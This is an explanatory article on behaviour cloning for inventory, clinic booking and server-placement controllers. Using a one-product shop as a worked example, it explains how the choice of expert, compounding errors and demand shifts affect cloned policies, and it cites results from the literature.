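# Imitation learning under changing demand: why cloned controllers do well on familiar demand and fail when it shifts

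## Background: copying a decision-maker whose task depends on demand

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by copying decisions that a person or another program has already made. For example, a planner who restocks a shop might check the shelves, pending deliveries and recent sales each morning, then decide how much to order. From a few thousand records of these situations and the resulting orders, a program can fit a function that maps situations to orders. That function can then do the ordering.

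The field calls a rule that maps what a controller observes to an action a *policy*. The source of the actions to copy is the *expert*, whether that is a person, a rule of thumb or an optimisation program. The simplest way to copy is *behaviour cloning*, which is ordinary supervised learning on the recorded pairs. If the record holds $N$ observations $x_i$ with expert actions $a_i^*$, the method picks the parameters $\theta$ of a policy $\pi_\theta$ (usually the weights of a neural network) that minimise

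$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(\pi_\theta(x_i),\,a_i^*\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the distance between the two actions; for an order quantity, the squared difference will do. The result is a *clone*. Behaviour cloning needs no model of how the environment works, and training is cheap, as Zare, Kebria and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning*, point out. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, has to discover good actions by trial and error from a score. But the formula treats every pair as a separate example, and in a task that runs over time today's action helps to decide tomorrow's observation. Much of the trouble with clones starts there.

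The first well-known clone was a small neural network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) describes how it turned a coarse camera image and laser range readings into a steering direction. The network learned from 1,200 simulated road images labelled with the correct steering direction, then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1991) presents a version that learned from about five minutes of watching a human driver. This version also needed artificially shifted images, because a driver who keeps to the middle of the road never shows how to return to it.

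### Where a good optimiser is too slow

In stock control, fleet dispatch and server allocation, the expert can be a program instead of a person. An optimiser can account for many possible futures and return a very good action, but it must solve a new problem at every decision, which takes time.

*Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) compares an expert with its clone in a simulated clinic. Patients ring one after another, and a receptionist must assign each caller to a physician or turn the caller away, while keeping room for urgent cases, which tend to ring late. At each call, the expert drew 30 possible futures and optimised over them. It needed about 31 hours for 1,000 test sessions with ten running in parallel, or roughly eleven seconds a call. The clone decided in milliseconds, and its average cost was 1678.5, 2% above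 the expert's 1647.2. A greedy rule that gives callers their preferred physician whenever possible had an average cost of 3380.1. Training the clone took 23.7 hours, including generating the expert labels, but this computing is done before deployment.

In stock control, speed is a slightly weaker reason to clone an optimiser than it first appears. Barati and Hu (2026), in *gym-invmgmt*, timed controllers on simulated supply networks over 30-period episodes. A stochastic program (an optimiser that plans against a tree of demand scenarios) took 10.28 seconds per episode, and an imitation policy took 0.27. The optimiser therefore needs about a third of a second per decision, which is fast enough for a firm that orders once a day. The argument for a clone depends on having many decisions to make, as with thousands of products and stores or long simulations, or a network so large that the scenario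 tree becomes unmanageable. Barati and Hu give the computation per episode for a learned policy as $C_{\text{train}}/N + C_{\text{infer}}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes that will use it, so running the optimiser takes less computation for a single plan.

Cloud operators must place a high volume of incoming virtual machines on physical servers. In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that reducing capacity fragmentation by 1% can save a worldwide service about $100 million a year. They train a policy to imitate a planner, partly to avoid repeated computation at that scale. Fleet control adds a second obstacle, because the expert in *Learning-based Online Optimization for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Fleet Control* (2023) plans vehicle routes using all future ride requests. An operator cannot run that planner live,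 however fast the hardware, but can run it later on recorded requests and use its routes as training data.

### What the controller moves and what it does not

All these tasks have a state that splits in two. One part responds to the controller: stock on hand, orders on the way, the positions of vehicles, the load on each server. The other part is demand, which arrives from outside. The literature calls the two parts endogenous and exogenous. Writing $x_t$ for the controlled part, $a_t$ for the action and $\xi_t$ for the demand of period $t$, the system moves by

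$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t),$$

while the law of $\xi_t$ may depend on past demand but never on the actions. In the setting of Sinclair and colleagues the designer knows $f$, since it is mostly bookkeeping, and the future of $\xi$ is the only unknown.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, formalised the split between the controlled and uncontrolled parts of the state so that they could remove the uncontrolled part and speed up learning. Sinclair and colleagues object that removing it is wrong for resource management, and they are right about stock. An order doesn't affect demand, but whether the order is good depends on demand, so a policy that ignores demand will be poor.

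When demand doesn't depend on the ordering policy, a log of last year's demand can test any policy. The log must record demand rather than sales, because sales figures leave out what customers wanted after the shop ran out. But customers sometimes react to stockouts. In an optional mode of the benchmark by Barati and Hu, each period with a stockout multiplies mean demand by 0.90 and each period without one multiplies it by 1.01, within limits, so demand takes about eleven periods without a stockout to recover from one stockout. When customers react this way, a clone's mistakes change later demand, so demand is no longer independent of the policy.

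### One product with steady demand

A shop that sells one product will serve as an example. Demand in each period is independent of demand in other periods and follows a Poisson distribution with mean 20 (the same mean that Barati and Hu use). Demand is therefore *stationary*, meaning that its probability distribution does not change over time. An order arrives two periods after the shop places it. Customers who find the shelf empty wait, so unmet demand becomes a backlog. At the end of each period, the shop pays 1 for every unit left on the shelf and 9 for every unit it owes customers.

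The quantity to watch is the *inventory position*: stock on hand plus stock on order minus the backlog. Suppose the shop orders at the start of period $t$ and thereby brings its position to $S$. By the start of period $t+2$ everything in that position has arrived, and nothing ordered later has. Meanwhile customers have taken, or will take before the period ends, the demand of periods $t$, $t+1$ and $t+2$. If $D$ is the total over those three periods, the shop ends period $t+2$ with $S-D$ units, a negative number meaning backlog. The expected cost of that period is

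$$C(S) = 1\cdot E[(S-D)^+] + 9\cdot E[(D-S)^+],$$

where $(y)^+$ is $y$ if positive and zero otherwise.

Raising $S$ by one unit costs 1 extra whenever $D \le S$ and saves 9 whenever $D > S$. It pays as long as $9\,P(D>S)$ exceeds $P(D\le S)$, so the best target is the smallest $S$ for which

$$P(D\le S) \ge \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9.$$

The fraction on the right is the critical ratio, which Barati and Hu credit to a 1951 paper by Arrow, Harris and Marschak. Demand over three periods is Poisson with mean 60 and standard deviation $\sqrt{60}\approx 7.7$, and its 90th percentile is 70. The expert therefore follows an *order-up-to rule*, ordering enough to bring the inventory position to 70. On average the shop ends a period with 10.4 units on the shelf and 0.4 owed, at a cost of $10.4 + 9\times 0.4$, or about 14. When costs are linear, orders carry no fixed charge and demand is stationary, no policy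 can do better in the long run without knowing demand in advance.

This expert takes so little computation that nobody needs to clone it, but it is a useful example because we know exactly what the right answer is and what a training record would contain. Once the position has reached 70, each period opens at 70 minus the last period's demand, so the record clusters around a position of 50 with an order of 20. In 99.7% of periods the opening position lies between 37 and 63, and the clone has almost nothing to copy outside that range.

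### Three changes after deployment

A clone that takes over the ordering can go wrong even if demand doesn't change. Suppose that at a position of 50 it orders 5 units where the expert would have ordered 20. After a period of average demand, the next period opens at 35. In the expert's record, a position that low follows only a demand of 35 or more, which occurs in fewer than two periods in a thousand. The clone therefore has hardly any examples to guide its next order, and a second bad order can move it further from the positions in that record. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) traces several classic difficulties of the field to this feedback from actions to inputs, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, calls the result *policy-induced* distribution shift.

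The example also shows that a clone's ability to recover from such an error depends on which rule it has learned. Once the position has reached 70, "order 70 minus the position" and "order what customers took last period" agree on every line of the expert's record. After the bad order, the first rule makes up the missing 15 units at the next opportunity, but the second never makes them up.

Demand can also push the system to a position that the clone hasn't seen in training. Suppose a builder makes a one-time purchase of 40 units on top of an ordinary day's 20, so the next period opens at a position of 10. Future demand follows the same distribution as before, so the correct order is still 70 minus the position, now 60 units, but the clone has no example near that position. Statisticians call this *covariate shift* because the distribution of inputs changes while the right output for each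 input stays the same. Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, treat it as a shortage of data, which can be fixed by collecting more where that is possible. Policy-induced shift is also a covariate shift, but it is caused by the clone's own orders.

A demand shift does more harm when it changes the right action for the same observation, which is called *concept shift*. If mean demand rises permanently from 20 to 30, demand over three periods averages 90, and the same calculation gives a target of about 102. A demand of 25 is about as likely under the new mean as under the old. When a period opened at a position of 45 after such a demand, the expert used to order 25 units, but the correct order is now 57. A clone whose inputs are the position and the last demand has plenty of examples of this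 observation, but they are all out of date. Taschin and colleagues describe the same problem at traffic lights, where after a change in traffic the same queues can be followed by quite different conditions in the next minute. A clone that keeps ordering up to 70 will owe units in most periods, and owing units costs more than holding them.

Some definitions of concept shift also require the distribution of inputs to stay the same, as in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025). Stock control will rarely meet that condition, because higher demand also lowers stock levels, so the controller faces unfamiliar states just as its learned actions become outdated. The type of shift also depends on what the controller observes. Barati and Hu distinguish *blind* controllers, which receive only past demand, from *informed* ones, which also receive the parameters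 of the current demand process. For an informed clone, a mean of 30 is a new input value, so the rise in demand is a covariate shift. For a blind clone, it is largely a concept shift, though a long enough demand history among its inputs would reveal the new mean.

All of this can look the same in the shop's daily figures, as low stock and a growing backlog. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn against inferring a change in the environment from a mismatch between training data and the data met in use, because a learned policy can produce that mismatch on its own. They leave identifying an unknown source from such data as an open problem. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. DAgger, which repeatedly asks the expert to label states the clone reaches, addresses the clone's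 own errors, but the labels are out of date if they assume a mean demand of 20 and the mean is now 30.

### What counts as success

A clone's *execution cost* is the cost that results when the clone itself places the orders. The clone succeeds if this cost is close to the expert's under the demand that actually occurs. In the example, the expert's cost at the training demand is 14 per period. A clone that in effect orders up to 75 has a cost of about 16, one that orders up to 65 has a cost of 17.4, and one that aims at average demand, 60, has a cost of 31. The squared difference between the clone's orders and the expert's does not capture the fact that errors of equal size differ in cost.

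When demand changes, "the expert" can mean either the fixed number 70 or the procedure that produced it. If it means the number, a perfect clone will still match it after demand rises to 30, and both will do badly. The clone should instead be compared with the procedure, rerun for the new demand. Sinclair and colleagues use a stricter yardstick, *regret*, which is the gap in expected return between a policy and the best possible policy that does not know the future. For this shop the two yardsticks coincide, because the recomputed order-up-to rule is the best policy once the new demand has settled. They can differ in real networks, where the optimisers are approximate, and a clone can then be very close to its expert while both are some way from the best.

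## Choosing the expert: what its labels assume about future demand

Whether today's order is right depends on future demand, so every expert has to account for it somehow. A designer who clones a person is limited to that person's recorded decisions, but one who clones a program can choose how much information about future demand the program uses, knowing that the clone will have less. Gawas and colleagues classify experts by how much of this information they use, and the one-product shop shows how much their orders can differ.

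### From greedy rules to clairvoyant plans

A *greedy* rule minimises the immediate cost and ignores later costs. A clone can copy it exactly because the rule uses no information that the clone lacks. But the rule is useless in the shop. An order takes two periods to arrive and can't change today's cost, so minimising today's cost gives no reason to order anything.

A plan based on *one forecast* treats predicted demand as certain, so it includes no safety stock. In the shop, this plan orders up to 60, which costs 31 instead of 14. The clone can reproduce the forecast if its inputs include the same demand history.

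A plan against *many sampled futures* accounts for uncertainty about demand. The program draws, say, 30 possible demand sequences and looks for the single order that does best on average, assuming that later orders can adapt to whichever sequence occurs. With enough samples, the shop again gets a target of about 70. This expert doesn't use the actual future demand, but it needs a probability distribution to sample from, and that distribution affects the clone only through the labels. Operations researchers call the method two-stage stochastic programming. A multi-stage version would also allow for information that arrives gradually, but Gawas and colleagues left it out of their experiments because it is intractable even for small instances.

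A *clairvoyant* expert, such as the fleet planner that uses all future ride requests, plans with the demand that actually occurred. Sinclair and colleagues give the resulting rule for stock with a delivery delay, which is that each order equals the demand in the period when it arrives. In the shop, that is two periods later. Every period then ends with no leftover stock and no unfilled orders, so the cost is zero. Qi, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning*, trained a replenishment network to copy the best orders for historical demand. The imitation policies that Barati and Hu tested also learned from a clairvoyant planner.

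A *human planner* may know things that the log doesn't record. For example, a builder may have phoned to announce a large purchase, and the order that follows is an unexplained jump in the clone's data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) bounds the loss from such private knowledge. The bound is the same when the expert has no private knowledge as when the clone's history contains all of it. A firm that wants to clone its planners should therefore log the phone calls and the promotion calendar too. Gawas and colleagues add that people can be inconsistent, and that large, reliable records of their decisions are hard to collect.

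### Copying a clairvoyant expert produces an average

The clairvoyant expert looks like the best one to copy, since no other expert has a lower cost. The trouble is that its orders depend on something the clone can't observe. Write $x$ for the clone's observation and $a^*$ for the expert's order. Among all the training examples with the same $x$, the expected squared error of a policy $\pi$ splits into two parts:

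$$E\big[(\pi(x)-a^*)^2\mid x\big]=\big(\pi(x)-E[a^*\mid x]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(a^*\mid x).$$

The clone has no influence on the variance. The best it can do is to make the other term zero, which means ordering

$$\pi(x)=E_{\text{train}}[a^*\mid x],$$

the average of the expert's orders over all the futures that followed $x$ in training. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove the equivalent result for a choice among a finite set of actions. The clone takes each action as often as the expert took it in situations that look identical to the clone.

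When the clairvoyant expert runs the shop, each order equals the demand two periods ahead, which is independent of everything the clone observes. The best-fitting clone therefore orders 20 units every period, whatever is on the shelf. This matches demand on average, but the clone never corrects random surpluses and shortfalls, so they accumulate. If the clone starts with an empty shelf and no backlog, then after 50 periods its net stock has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50\times 20}\approx 32$ units, and the expected cost of that period is about 126. More data wouldn't help, because this clone already has the lowest possible prediction error.

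The average is also taken over the futures in the training record, so it builds the training demand process into the clone. The 20 in this example is the old mean demand. If mean demand rises to 30, the clone falls another 10 units behind every period, and none of its inputs can correct this.

Averaging also hides cautious actions, because an expert that knows the future never needs them. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which has to be found by trial and error. The others are unlocked. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the rest give −2, but only the expert knows which one gives 2. The expert always opens that door, so the clone learns to open one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors in all, the clone's average reward is −2/3. The expert never tries to find the code, so the record contains no example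 of the action that would have been best for the clone. For the same reason, the stock records of an expert that knows future demand contain no safety stock.

*JD.com Improves Fulfillment Efficiency with Data-driven Integrated Assortment Planning and Inventory Allocation* (2025) reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com successfully implemented the method of Qi and colleagues, but that the original algorithm performed poorly when demand fluctuated. Averaged labels would produce that result, but so would several other faults, and the paper doesn't separate them.

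If a clone fails because its expert has information the clone lacks, an expert with less information may be better to copy. Weihs and colleagues found that a clone that could see only part of a small grid world learned best from experts whose view was closest to its own. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) similarly argues that in robotic manipulation and video games, a clone's performance on unseen tasks depends on what the expert knew while demonstrating as well as on the number of demonstrations.

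### Scoring actions instead of copying them

Knowledge of past futures is still worth using, and Sinclair and colleagues show how with a sailing example. A sailor must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. The trip times are:

| Wind | Probability | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

Route 2 is plainly the right choice. But a clairvoyant expert takes route 1 whenever the wind is from the west, because the trip then takes 50 by route 1 and 51 by route 2, so route 1 is the recorded action 51% of the time. A clone that reproduces these frequencies has an average trip time of about 51. A clone that always takes the more frequent action always takes route 1 and averages 74.5. Both clones learn from how often each route is faster and ignore the margin, which is 1 when route 1 is faster and 99 when route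 2 is.

The remedy is to keep the margins. For each action, compute how well things would have gone on each recorded future, average those values, and only then choose. In a task with many steps, the value of an action has to include what happens afterwards, and here a *hindsight planner* comes in: an optimiser that finds the best sequence of later actions for a known future. The score of action $a$ in state $s$ at time $t$ is

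$$Q_t^{\dagger}(s,a)=E\big[r(s,a,\xi_t)+H_{t+1}(s',\xi_{>t})\big],$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next state and $H_{t+1}$ the best total reward obtainable from there on if all later demand $\xi_{>t}$ is known. The policy $\pi^\dagger$ takes the action with the highest score. It commits to an action before averaging over futures, so it needs no knowledge of the actual future.

The many-futures expert does the same calculation with sampled futures, since it also chooses one present action for all of them and lets later actions adapt. In the shop, a planner given later demand can correct today's order at almost no further cost. An order's average score therefore depends almost entirely on the cost $C(S)$ of the period in which it arrives, and the best-scoring target is within a unit of 70. This target includes safety stock, even though the same clairvoyant information earlier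 produced a constant order of 20.

Sinclair and colleagues train a network to reproduce these choices. Their method, *hindsight learning*, repeats four steps:

1. Pick a recorded demand trace.
2. Run the current policy through a simulator on that trace and record the states it reaches.
3. At each of these states, try every action and use the hindsight planner to score it on the rest of the trace.
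4. Add the scores to the data collected so far, refit the policy and return to step 1.

The states come from the policy's own runs, as in DAgger, but the labels are scores for all actions instead of one correct action. Each score refers to a single trace. Refitting the network averages the scores across traces, because its inputs don't identify the trace. One version of the method predicts the scores and takes the highest-scoring action. Another, Hindsight MAC, shifts the policy's probabilities directly towards high-scoring actions.

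The hindsight planner's scores are too optimistic because they assume knowledge of the future from the next step on, which no real policy will have. In a constructed example, a buyer may accept one of three offers and must decide on each before learning its value. The first offer's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the other two between 0 and 0.9. The buyer should take the first, which is worth 0.5 on average, since each later offer averages only 0.45. But the hindsight planner values waiting at 0.6, the average of the larger of the two later offers, even though the buyer can't know which is larger. A policy that follows these scores therefore waits and loses 0.05 on average. If the game repeats, the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

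Optimism by itself does no harm if it inflates all actions equally. What counts is the difference in inflation between the action that $\pi^\dagger$ takes and the action that the best feasible policy $\pi^*$ would take. With $Q^*$ for the true value of an action under the best feasible policy, the *hindsight bias* is

$$\Delta_t^{\dagger}(s)=\big[Q_t^{\dagger}-Q_t^{*}\big](s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))-\big[Q_t^{\dagger}-Q_t^{*}\big](s,\pi^{*}(s)).$$

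Sinclair and colleagues prove that the regret of $\pi^\dagger$ is at most the sum of these biases over the states that $\pi^\dagger$ itself visits. For a policy $\pi$ learned from $N$ recorded traces of length $T$, they show that with probability $1-\delta$

$$\text{Regret}(\pi)\le 2T\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}E\big[\bar\Delta_t^{\dagger}(S_t)\big]+o(1),$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $\bar\Delta^\dagger$ is the bias measured on the recorded traces. In words, the loss has a part that shrinks as the log grows, a part due to hindsight bias that more data won't remove, and a remainder that vanishes as training continues. The proof assumes that the network can represent the scoring policy for those traces. That is a substantial assumption: *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when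 the expert's policy lies outside the learner's range, access to the expert's action values brings no better statistical guarantee.

When items arrive independently in bin packing, the total loss from bias stays below a constant however long the task runs. Nobody knows how large the bias is for placing virtual machines on servers, so Sinclair and colleagues tested the method by experiment. They replayed requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud on 80 simulated servers, in one-day episodes of five-minute steps, with the lifetime of each virtual machine known on arrival. The baseline was Best Fit, a standard rule that picks the server with the least room left over. Hindsight MAC kept an average of 4.33 fewer servers active than Best Fit, close to the upper bound of 4.96 from a planner with full knowledge of the requests. Three standard reinforcement-learning methods did slightly worse than Best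 Fit.

The gains were smaller on five real clusters, where lifetimes were unknown and a heuristic had to replace the exact planner. Over a 44-day test, hindsight learning saved between 0.02 and 3.20 servers per cluster, with a statistically significant gain on three of the five. Demand was non-stationary throughout, so the method can work under some ordinary drift. But the experiment didn't control how far demand moved, and the regret bound doesn't cover such movement because it requires the recorded traces to be independent draws from the same distribution that will generate demand in use. In the shop, a target of 70 would still score best on the old traces after mean demand rose.

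A designer can also train a policy without an expert. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, replay demand traces through a simulator, add up the cost of the policy's own orders and adjust the network to reduce that cost. Later orders come from the policy rather than from a planner that knows future demand, so there is no hindsight bias. On four types of stock problem with a known or bounded optimum, the average gap to the optimum was below 0.35%. The method needs costs that vary smoothly with the order quantity, which rules out a fixed charge per order. It still depends on past demand, because Alvo and colleagues also treat their traces as independent draws from one population.

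### The same task with different experts

Gawas and colleagues measured how much the choice of expert matters in a simulated clinic. About 100 patients call per session, a quarter of them urgent, and four physicians have 20 appointment slots each. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 if the patient is urgent and 50 if routine, and booking a patient with a physician other than the preferred one carries a tenth of that penalty. For each expert, they simulated 4,000 training sessions, which gave about 400,000 labelled decisions, and fitted the same small network. They then tested every clone on 1,000 new sessions. In a second experiment, they spread the 4,000 training sessions over 400 rounds of DAgger.

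| Expert | Cost of clone, labelled once | Urgent patients turned away | Training hours | Cost of clone, interactive labelling | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant | 2137.4 | 15.0% | 0.5 | 1957.0 | 13.5 |
| One forecast | 1961.9 | 11.4% | 1 | 1943.3 | 18.3 |
| 5 futures | 1758.3 | 7.7% | 3.8 | 1748.2 | 17.0 |
| 15 futures | 1695.1 | 6.1% | 12.1 | 1693.5 | 25.8 |
| 30 futures | 1678.5 | 6.0% | 23.7 | 1674.2 | 45.2 |

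The clairvoyant expert had a cost of 1299.2 and turned away 1.2% of urgent patients. The 30-future expert had a cost of 1647.2. So the expert with the lowest cost produced the clone with the highest cost. Urgent patients account for nearly all of the 459 difference between the clairvoyant and 30-future clones, since turning away an extra 9% of 25 urgent patients at 200 each adds 450. The clairvoyant expert reserves exactly the capacity the day will need, but its clone has no access to future demand and reserves too little.

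An additional experiment shows that the 30-future expert does not win simply because its labels draw on more futures. Gawas and colleagues sampled 30 futures, solved each one separately as if it were certain, and trained the clone on the frequencies of the resulting actions. This took 23.3 hours, about as long as the 30-future expert, yet the clone's cost was 1942.2, barely below the 1948.4 it reached with five futures. The two-stage program uses the same kind of sampled futures but has to give the current caller the same answer in all of them. This requirement makes it consider how much better one answer is than another in each future, as in the sailing example, instead of just counting how many futures favor each answer.

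Interactive labelling improved the clairvoyant clone by 8.5% and the 30-future clone by only 0.2%. In the shop example, stock always fits the coming demand when the clairvoyant expert is in charge, so the record contains no examples of recovering from a bad position. When the clone is in charge, the expert has to label positions that don't fit. The expert's order is then the demand of the next three periods minus the current inventory position, which averages to 60 minus the position. With these labels, the clone learns to correct its errors, and its cost settles at about 31 instead of growing. But its target is still only that of the one-forecast plan, because averaging removes the safety stock.

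The result was very similar in the clinic. With interactive labels, the clairvoyant expert's pattern of rejections came to resemble the one-forecast expert's, and the clairvoyant expert's clone ended at 1957.0, close to the one-forecast clone's 1943.3. DAgger closed about two-fifths of the gap to the 30-future clone. More labels from the same expert can't close the rest, because they don't supply the missing information. The 30-future expert already allows for uncertainty, so its own sessions contain most of the states its clone will reach, and DAgger had little left to correct.

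None of these clones faced a change in demand, because their training and test sessions came from the same generator. The 30-future expert drew its futures from the true arrival law, updated with the calls received so far. A real clinic would have to estimate that law, and the labels would become outdated if arrivals changed. Gawas and colleagues also warn that urgent patients who call late make foresight unusually valuable, so this task may favour the many-futures expert more than other tasks would.

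For steady demand, the results support planning against many sampled futures, although training takes 23.7 hours, compared with 0.5 for the clairvoyant expert. Using five futures takes 3.8 hours and closes over four-fifths of the gap between the clairvoyant and 30-future clones, which is a far better use of time than 13.5 hours of interactive labelling by the clairvoyant expert. The solver doesn't need to be exact either. In the interactive experiment with 30 futures, letting it stop within 2% of the optimum instead of 1% cut training from 99.4 to 45.2 hours and raised the clone's cost only from 1670.8 to 1674.2. A tolerance of 10% cut training to 26.0 hours but raised the cost to 1715.8. If the demand process changes, the operator has to generate the labels again, using futures drawn from the new process.

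## Fitting the clone: how errors add up over an episode when demand stays the same

Whichever expert the designer picks, the clone will copy it imperfectly. Suppose the clone chooses a wrong action in 1% of the situations the expert meets, and then makes 30 decisions on its own. If each wrong decision spoiled only its own period, an episode would contain 0.3 spoiled periods on average. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the episode's length, which here allows up to 9 spoiled periods on average. They assume the environment works the same way in use as in training, which for a shop means that the distribution of demand stays the same.

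### The quadratic bound

Let an episode have $T$ decisions, and scale the costs so that each period costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with a deterministic expert at decision $t$, in the states that the expert reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities over the episode. The proof follows an episode up to the clone's first mistake:

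1. Run the expert and the clone side by side, from the same start and with the same demand. Until the clone first disagrees, both are in the same state, so the clone meets only the kinds of states that fill the expert's record. *This step needs the same demand law in training and in use.*
2. The probability that the clone has made a mistake by decision $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_1+\dots+\epsilon_t$.
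3. Before the first mistake the clone pays what the expert pays. After it, assume the worst: the clone pays 1 more than the expert in every remaining period.

Writing $J$ for the expected total cost of an episode and $\pi^*$ for the expert, the three steps give

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\epsilon_i\;=\;\sum_{i=1}^{T}(T-i+1)\,\epsilon_i\;\le\;T^2\epsilon .$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=30$, the bound is 9 out of a possible 30. If the 1% risk is the same at every decision, the expected loss is smaller, 4.2, because many first mistakes come late. This figure comes from a sum given in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), in which a first mistake at decision $t$ has probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils $T-t+1$ periods. About 26% of episodes contain a mistake, and those lose 16 periods on average.

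Three states are enough to produce the full loss of 9. At the start, the expert turns left into a good state and stays there with zero loss. A right turn leads to a bad state with no way out, where the loss is 1 in every period, including the first. Suppose the clone turns right with probability 0.3 and makes no mistakes in the good state. Its error rate, averaged over the expert's 30 decisions, is $0.3/30=0.01$, and its expected loss is $0.3\times 30=9$. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) has a version with an imperfect expert, who takes the good branch with probability 0.9 while the clone takes it with probability 0.85, so a difference of 0.05 in one decision affects every later period.

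The bound depends heavily on the assumption in step 3. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks with a single cost at the end, such as grasping an object, where the robot either succeeds or fails. The bound then falls to $T\epsilon$, or 0.3.

Cloning also doesn't always produce the worst case that an error rate permits. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, behaviour cloning makes no mistakes after seeing one expert episode. But they also construct harder problems in which every method, even one that can query the expert during training, loses on the order of $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$ after $N$ expert episodes, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. In these problems, the learner has to guess in any state not visited during training, because other states give no information about the right action there. A stock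 clone is better placed because it can apply what it learns at a position of 50 to a position of 45.

### Mistakes that the next order repairs

In the one-product shop, the effects of most mistakes don't last. When the earlier clone orders 5 units instead of 20, the position rises to 55 instead of 70, and the period that depends on this order costs about 57 instead of 14. If the next order brings the position back to 70, the mistake adds only about 43 in total. A surplus takes longer to clear because the shop can't send stock back. Ordering 100 units too many costs roughly 280 over five periods. Neither total grows with the length of the episode.

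Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, accordingly suggests reading $T$ as the length of time that one mistake can propagate, which may be much shorter than the episode. What sets this length in the shop is the rule that the clone has learned. Suppose that each order is off by 2 units, up or down with equal chance:

| Rule the clone has learned | Effect of an error on the position | Extra cost over 30 periods |
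|---|---|---|
| Order 70 minus the position | Gone at the next order | about 13 |
| Order what customers took last period | Stays for good | about 210 |

Both rules fit the expert's record equally well, but the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ under the order-up-to rule and roughly in proportion to $T^2$ under the other.

A network that receives both the position and the last demand can also learn a blend, ordering $w\,(70-\text{position})+(1-w)\,(\text{last demand})$. Every value of $w$ fits the record perfectly. An error in the position is multiplied by $1-w$ each period, so at $w=\tfrac12$ a shortfall of 15 units becomes 7.5 and then 3.75. Leaving last demand out of the inputs forces $w=1$, which does no harm while demand is steady but gives the clone no sign that demand has changed.

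An order-up-to clone can do well without any corrective data because the inventory position it takes as input reflects its last mistake, and the rule it has copied already corrects for that. The clinic experiment fits this account, since interactive labelling barely improved the clone of the 30-future expert.

### Three regimes

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* sorts tasks by whether the clone's family of policies includes the expert's policy and whether the expert's demonstrations cover the states the clone will reach.

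In the *easy* regime, the family contains the expert, so enough data drives both $\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$ to zero. The order-up-to rule falls in this regime because its order is a straight-line function of the position. A linear clone with the position as its only input therefore recovers the rule exactly from two records at different positions.

In the *hard* regime, the family doesn't contain the expert, and the clone reaches states that the expert never visits. Some error remains however much data the designer collects, and nothing in the record shows how to recover from it. Bagnell describes a driving game in which a linear clone left the road three or four times per lap. Its error on held-out data was close to its training error, and no amount of extra data kept it on the road. The clone of the shop's clairvoyant expert is in this regime too.

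Between the two lies what the paper calls the *Goldilocks* regime. The family still lacks the expert, but the expert visits every state that the clone visits, if more rarely. If no state is more than $C$ times as common under the clone as under the expert, and one wrong action costs at most $u$ when the expert makes all later decisions, then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\le \min\big(T\,C\,u\,\epsilon,\;T^2\epsilon\big).$$

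The proof adds up the cost of the clone's wrong actions over the states that the clone visits, and then replaces those states with the expert's at the price of the factor $C$. *The cost $u$ must refer to the demand law in use, and the bound assumes that this is also the law behind the record.*

A clone that aims at 65 instead of 70 illustrates the size of $C$. It typically opens a period at a position of 45, which is about twice as common under the clone as under the expert. A position of 35 is about twelve times as common. The ratio keeps rising at lower positions, so strictly no finite $C$ exists. Those positions are too rare to matter much, so a worst-case constant can make a mild problem look much more serious than it is.

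The same work tested plain behaviour cloning on standard simulated control tasks, using 25 expert episodes and seven random seeds. On balancing a pole, expert and clone both scored the maximum of 500. The clone scored 4605 to the expert's 4487 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 3258 to the expert's 3554 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. The gap was largest on the four-legged Ant, where the clone scored 3353 and the expert 4186, though both scores varied widely. The paper concludes that these benchmarks are in the easy regime. They can't show the benefit of a method designed to stop errors from compounding, because plain cloning leaves almost no error to correct. Where earlier work had reported poor clones, better optimisation and different network types usually produced reasonable ones.

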